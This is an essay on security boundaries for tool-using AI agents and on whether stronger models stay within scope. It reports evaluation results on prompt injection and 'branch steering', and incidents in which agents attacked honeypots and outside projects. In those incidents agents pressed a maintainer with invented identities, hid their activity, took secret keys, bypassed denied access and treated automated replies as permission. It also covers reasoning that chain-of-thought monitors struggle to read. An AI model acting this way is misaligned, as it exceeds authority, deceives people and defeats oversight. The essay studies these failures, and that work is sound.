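Fixing a plan in advance seems least practical for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen after every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen and includes branches for what might appear there. For example, the program might use a quarantined model to check whether a cookie banner is visible, and close the banner if it is.

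These plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. The agent still uses only 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Fides, a related design that consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. The figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, and it counts a task as a success if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the isolated system completed 28%. A user who can't tell which of five attempts succeeded would get a success rate closer to 28%. The choice of tasks also favours the unprotected model, which may have completed some of them by luck.

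The branches weaken the boundary as well. An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still be able to send the program down a branch that suits them by misleading the quarantined model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it succeeded against both defences they tried. Policies are little help here. A rule can detect a request to send money, but the effect of a click at a certain position depends on what is displayed there.

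### Boundaries that leave the loop alone

A developer can avoid much of this cost by letting the model read its tools' output as usual and restricting what it can do next. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which values the tool may receive, how much data it returns, and how much authority one agent can pass to another.

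*Kairos* (2026) compares two such systems, Progent and its own, with CaMeL on AgentDojo. These are the results for one of the three models it tested:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 28.3% |
| Progent | 82.1% | 5.4% |
| Kairos | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| CaMeL, with policies | 40.4% | 0.4% |

Here Kairos prevented nearly all the attacks and lost 2.4 points of performance, while CaMeL prevented slightly more and lost 46.6 points. CaMeL also did worse in *SecureClaw* (2026), where it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw, which also keeps the usual loop, completed 59 each. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL completed about 30% of ordinary tasks and used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 3.25 million for the paper's own system. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that CaMeL is slow because its models have to write programs,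 which are longer than ordinary tool requests.

All four of these papers propose alternatives to CaMeL, so their authors had less reason to get the best performance out of it. CaMeL's structure also has a benefit the benchmark can't measure, which is that it prevents injected text from adding steps to a plan, even if the attack is new. In an ordinary loop, the text can still influence what the model decides to do, and the defence has to recognise each harmful action.

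A boundary can also seem to interfere little with legitimate work because part of it isn't working. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate that checks actions before they run. The gate lowered the rate of successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5% and ordinary task success from 86.6% to 79.7%. But its list of fields to check included "recipient", while the email tool in the AgentDojo benchmark uses "recipients", so the gate never checked where emails were going. The recipient check therefore blocked no legitimate emails and offered no protection. By contrast, AgentDojo's own tool filter stopped every attack but left the agent able to complete only 25% of its tasks.

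An enforced boundary can reduce an agent's performance by anything from a few points to more than half, depending heavily on whether the boundary restricts what the model reads or what it can do.

### Software checks and human approval

A person could judge whether the bill in the file looks genuine, and the developers of TypeGuard suggest asking the user to confirm such cases. But human approval has a cost in time, which Gwern's economic argument emphasises, and Amdahl's law makes it possible to calculate. This is a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share $h$ of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs $s$ times faster, then

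$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

Suppose 5% of the work stays at human speed. If the job were instead fully automated, with a software check that added 10% to its running time, the speed-up would be $s/1.1$, where $s$ is the speed-up without the check. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real agents.

| Speed of the automated work, $s$ | Speed-up with human approval | Speed-up with a software check |
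|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 45.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 909 |

With human approval, the speed-up stays below 20 however fast the automated part becomes. Approval removes 31% of the possible speed-up when $s$ is 10 and 98% when $s$ is 1,000, while the software check removes about 9% in every case. So if more capable systems are also faster, the share lost to human approval rises with capability, but the share lost to a software check does not, provided the check's overhead is proportional to running time.

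People can respond by approving less often. At 1,000 times human speed, a job that would take a person ten hours takes 36 seconds, and keeping 90% of the speed-up leaves about four seconds for approval. That is enough time to confirm one payment to a familiar supplier, but not to review the whole job. A company would have to reserve approval for rare and serious actions, where the delay matters less than the possible harm.

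Planning in advance can reduce the wait for human approval. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan lacked this approval, CaMeL would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after hours of analysis. *CaMeLoT* checks the plan against such rules before anything runs and returns it to the planner for repair if it breaks one. A person could then see the request early and answer it while the agent does other work.

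The overhead of software checks won't always stay proportional to the rest of the work either. A check that waits for an outside service, like one that waits for a person, takes just as long when everything else gets faster. Overhead can also shrink relative to the task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) found that the overhead of its access controls was largely fixed, so it was heavy on short tasks and much less noticeable on longer ones. The overhead of a check that has to understand a superhuman system's plans could grow as the plans become harder to follow.

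### Will stronger models pay less?

The results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that stronger models lose less when they have to plan without seeing the data. On the AgentDojo tasks, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 24% of their successes under multi-CaMeL, while the three older models lost 65% to 74%. On AssetOpsBench, the two stronger models lost 23% and 9%, and the others lost 33% to 58%. Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the planning model. On 17 computer tasks, the best of nine planning models completed 12, and the weaker ones often left out fallbacks that their plans needed. Foerster and colleagues expect this kind of planning to improve as models reason better, without changes to the design.

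That trend is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the boundary, but five models from three companies, which differ in much more than capability, are a small basis for a forecast about superhuman systems. The benchmarks also stay the same while the work people give to agents changes. If stronger agents get longer and more open-ended jobs, more of each job will depend on what the agent discovers along the way. The boundary's cost could then rise in actual use even while AgentDojo results show it falling.

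A stronger planner might also reduce the drawbacks of an enforced boundary by weakening it. Garby and colleagues saw this happen in CaMeL with its policies off. Asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could turn each instruction in the file into a call to the matching tool. The program still followed a plan fixed in advance, but whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did. Adding more branches to a plan has the same effect to a lesser degree.

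To find out whether costs really fall, researchers could apply one boundary to several generations of models from the same company. For generation $g$, let $R_g^{free}$ be the success rate without the boundary and $R_g^{bounded}$ the rate with it. The share of performance lost is then

$$c_g = 1 - \frac{R_g^{bounded}}{R_g^{free}}.$$

They would need to measure $c_g$ on a fixed set of tasks and on a set made harder with each generation so that the unrestricted model always succeeds about half the time. A fall in $c_g$ on the fixed set alone would show that old tasks had become easy to plan. A fall on both sets would be much better evidence that the boundary can survive further progress.

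Researchers should also record why each restricted run failed. If the plan lacked a necessary step, a better planner might have succeeded, but if a policy blocked a legitimate action, the remedy is a better policy, an endorsement or a person's approval. Jing and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure task success and overhead alongside security, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds false denials, delay and the burden on users. Researchers would also need to test each generation of models with new attacks, because a boundary with low overhead is of little use if the model has learned to plan around it.

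Some of the measured loss may come from lack of practice, as in the comparison of readable and opaque memory, because current models mostly train in an ordinary loop. Garby and colleagues suspect this of RANDORI, where models had to write in a programming language they had never seen. If most of the gap disappeared once a model had trained within the boundary, today's figures would be a poor guide to what a superhuman system would lose. Even then, tasks that policies forbid would remain impossible until someone changed the rules.

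## Do more capable systems keep to the boundaries they are given?

If a model always kept to its limits, developers could drop most enforcement and avoid the performance loss it causes in designs such as CaMeL. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its goal is models that stay within their authorised scope so reliably that outside protections never have to intervene.

To keep to a limit, an agent has to recognise what lies beyond it and then leave that alone. An agent that deletes a failing test because of a comment in the test file has lost track of where its instructions come from. Another agent might do the same damage without that confusion, deleting the test to make its results look better while knowing that the test belongs to the programmer.

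### Telling instructions from data

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge a passage's source more by its style than by its label. Models can therefore mistake data for instructions, and tests of prompt injection give some idea of how often this causes trouble.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, states that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attacks that put malicious instructions into third-party content, up from a previous score of 96.23%. It also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a harder set of 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% against a version of Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

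Even a small failure rate adds up over a long job. If an agent met 100 such attacks and each had an independent 0.21% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%. At the earlier rate of 3.77%, it would be 98%. Real attacks aren't independent, so these figures show only roughly how much the risk has fallen and how much remains.

The newer model does better, but OpenAI also trained it against an automated attacker, so greater capability may not be the cause. The tests also don't establish that the model distinguishes passages by their source. It might reject "send me the passwords" because the request is harmful, whoever wrote it. Researchers could learn more by using a harmless instruction, such as "reply in French", placing it in the user's request in some runs and in a file the agent reads in others, and checking whether the model's response depends on the source.

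### Knowing what the harness supplies

An agent also needs to know which functions it has. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a search tool, but the tool was unavailable. Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. In a broader OpenAI test, Sol made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 12.2% of cases, and Astra did so in 4.2%.

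Either result could reflect honesty more than self-knowledge. A model that conceals a failed search gets the same score as one that has lost track of whether it searched. OpenAI classifies the search test under deception, which fits concealment better than confusion.

No published study seems to measure the self-model boundary directly in a working agent. Hao and Ho changed models' self-descriptions and tested their choices in written scenarios, but they didn't test whether an agent can identify the parts of its own system. A direct test could stop an agent halfway through repairing auth.ts and show it unlabelled passages, including a command it wrote, output from the shell, a summary from the harness and a sentence from another model's run. The agent would have to name the source of each passage and identify which components enforce permissions, store its memory and cap the number of rounds.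 Repeating the test on several generations of models would show whether this knowledge improves or declines with capability.

The summary from the harness might be the hardest passage to classify, because an agent may have no other record of its past. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) started most of their simulated runs with a compaction summary of earlier failed attempts. The model under test had never made those attempts. The evaluators had supplied its apparent past, much as if someone had filled Otto's notebook before giving it to him.

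### Two incidents in July 2026

There is far more evidence about authority, partly because agents have exceeded theirs in real incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

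OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and network controls. Based on the incident, it is also developing tests of how agents with separate tasks find one another, exchange information and coordinate, and when this leads them beyond their assigned work. One test gave an agent access to a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out such behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But an evaluator who assesses each agent alone could miss what several can do together.

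The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

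None of these agents escaped from its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. As OpenAI points out, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack, but nobody told them explicitly what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The agents could therefore reach much more than the evaluators meant them to touch, and little except the instructions marked what was off limits. AISI now advises that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

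### Two tests with opposite results

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and planted an easier target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure. An agent stuck on its assigned problem could get an answer by attacking the honeypot, but it did not have permission to do so. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The launch announcement gives 48% for Sol and zero for Astra, and a later run of a slightly updated test gave 59.6% and zero.

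Souly and colleagues at AISI tested the same models in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Help Net Security, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though the team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
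|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Very difficult or impossible hacking problems | Difficult challenges, usually after a summary of failed attempts |
| Forbidden target | Planted services near the assigned target | Software projects on a simulated internet |
| Statement of scope | The model had to infer that the planted services were off limits | Instructions listed the networks in scope, without mentioning the internet |
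| What counted | A substantial attack on a planted service | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and much more dangerous in AISI's. A difference in ability may explain part of this reversal. AISI's figure counts only runs in which the model completed a long series of actions, and some runs ended early because the model got stuck or ran out of turns. A weaker model could therefore score lower without being any more careful. Ability mattered less in OpenAI's test because the honeypot was comparatively easy to attack.

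Training is another possible reason. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose in Astra's training, although it says it built no honeypot exercises for the purpose. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company took care to teach Astra to stay "in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A learned habit of leaving a test's infrastructure alone might not extend to a stranger's software project. OpenAI warns that two planted services are limited evidence about other settings.

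The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. A model that suspects a honeypot may leave it alone, while one that thinks the internet is simulated may attack because nobody would be hurt. Souly and colleagues think such awareness may have caused some of Astra's behaviour in their simulation, but they still consider the behaviour concerning. In OpenAI's test, Astra's written reasoning about being tested mostly concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also discussed how the honeypot was built. This is some evidence against the idea that Astra behaved well only because it had recognised the honeypot. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately, found explicit signs of test awareness in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were little evidence about the model either way.

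The wording of the instructions had a large effect. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope, the number of runs with attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Most of the violations seem to have depended on a gap in the instructions, but a few occurred even without one.

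The count of zero violations in OpenAI's test also has a margin of error. If $n$ independent runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without a violation, for example, it could be as high as about 1%. This margin applies only to further runs of the same test, not to a different situation such as AISI's.

### Limits in ordinary work

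OpenAI also tested less dramatic restrictions on agents doing office work or programming. In Codex, an automatic reviewer can block a risky command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. Other restrictions come from the agent's environment, such as a message that access is denied.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
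| Tried to get around a warning or denied access | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated programming work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. OpenAI replayed each task up to its final stage and let both models finish it. At these rates, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags for Astra and about 1,350 for Sol. If people gave Astra slightly more than twice as many tasks as Sol because it was more useful, both would produce the same number of flags.

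Capability alone doesn't explain these results. Within the GPT-5.6 series, the weaker Luna attacked the honeypot in 19.7% of runs in the updated test, far less often than Sol. But in the workplace test, Luna and Sol had similar rates of unintended outcomes, and a third model, Terra, had a lower rate than either. OpenAI changed its training between the series, so Astra's improvement is better evidence that training can make models respect limits than that greater capability does.

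The improvement did not continue smoothly. OpenAI suspended the launch of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the suspension to doubts about whether safeguards would be enough for future models. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's most difficult hacking exercise in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The exercise did not measure whether the model stays within its authorised scope, but greater hacking ability makes any remaining violations more dangerous.

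### Knowing a line and crossing it

It would be easy to read these violations as evidence that stronger systems lose the boundary between themselves and everything they can use. But a person who takes a colleague's car without asking knows whose car it is. Let $K$ mean that the agent recognises a target as outside its authority, and $V$ that it acts on the target anyway. Then

$$P(V) = P(V \mid K)\,P(K) + P(V \mid \text{not } K)\,P(\text{not } K).$$

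An agent with a violation rate of 30% could be recognising every forbidden target and attacking 30% of them anyway, or it could be attacking only the 30% it fails to recognise as forbidden. Clearer labels would help only in the second case, which is also the only one where the violations are evidence of a lost boundary.

When Astra crosses a boundary, it often seems to know that it is doing so. Souly and colleagues found that it frequently reasoned about the scope of its task and sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope. Its reasons included that the attack would be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route remained. The AISI incident in July supports the same interpretation. When someone publicly challenged the agent's contribution, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It would be hard for an agent to deceive a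 project's maintainer without representing the maintainer as a separate person who can say no.

OpenAI's replay of programming tasks includes similar cases. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were appearing twice, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another case, the normal route for adding users to a workspace rejected Astra's request. Although the rejection made the boundary clear, Astra made the change directly in the database.

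The clearest sign of confusion in the AISI tests is that Astra treated an automatic message as permission. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission for a particular action in 82% of runs. The harness always replied with the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. Astra took this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

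In at least some runs, Astra correctly worked out that the harness had written the message and still relied on it as if a person had agreed. This differs from ordinary prompt injection, where the model misjudges a passage's source. A harness that paused the task until a person replied would have helped in those runs, but a better ability to distinguish the user from the harness would not have.

AISI can't yet say when the agents in its July incident understood that they were acting on real people and organisations. An agent that mistakes the world for a simulation has lost the important boundary between a test and real life, which is different from the boundary between itself and its tools.

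### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

One way to distinguish a confused agent from a knowing one is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI also uses a second model to watch this reasoning for signs of misconduct. To measure how well such a monitor works, it uses a score called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = TPR \times TNR,$$

where $TPR$ is the share of runs with the behaviour in question that the monitor detects, and $TNR$ is the share of other runs that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72.

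The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it was given only the chain of thought. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed, and much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when given only the actions, but generally worse when given both.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra can also do more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that it can hide the reasoning for a complex task inside unrelated text.

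OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these concerns come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. But the monitor's lower scores on chains of thought come from a set of tests without that instruction. OpenAI takes the decline seriously. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the company's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

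The decline also makes some of the encouraging results less certain. OpenAI relied on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour in the replayed programming tasks. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the monitor may have missed more of Astra's violations, and the true improvement could be smaller than measured. The honeypot result is less affected because an attack on a planted service leaves evidence in the agent's actions.

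Here, greater capability does seem to have come with some loss of a boundary, because work that earlier models did in readable text now happens inside the network. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose together with its ability to work without written reasoning, especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by directly rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning, and it is investigating whether it can reverse the change. Evidence from one model doesn't establish that the loss is unavoidable. Monitors can still see the model's actions, so software outside the model can still block them.

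### Who answers for an agent's acts

*When the Machine Starts to Act*, which introduces a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, proposes four criteria for when an AI system's output stops being advice and becomes an act. The output must change something outside the system, the system must have chosen the means, and the result must be hard to undo and must matter for people, their rights or their resources. Once an output meets these criteria, the paper argues, responsibility can fragment among the people who built, connected and used the system.

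In AISI's July incident, Anthropic had trained the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions. AISI had opened the internet connection and had the safeguards turned off, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. Changing any of these might have prevented some of the actions, but identifying them as causes does not settle how to divide the responsibility. When one agent used accounts that another had left behind, it was hard to say even which run had produced an action.

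The automatic reply in AISI's later simulation presents a different problem. If Astra had done the same thing in a real deployment, nobody would have considered its request. The "permission" would have been a standard line that a programmer put into the harness to keep the agent working when no one was there to answer. A company might still have argued that the agent asked for permission and received it, and a log that recorded only "user approved" would have made that argument look stronger than it was. The log would need to record which person or program sent the reply.

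The post proposes three remedies: records that let people reconstruct how an action happened, ways to interrupt or reverse it, and limits on what a system may do. The less a model's reasoning reveals, the less people can learn from the records about why it acted. A payment limit or a delay before deletion works even if people don't know why the model acted.

An agent may harm people who have no connection with any of the companies involved. According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Someone whose information was in such a file would have little reason to care whether the model or the harness made the decision. Companies can agree on who is responsible for each permission before they grant it, even when nobody can say exactly which component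 will decide to use it.
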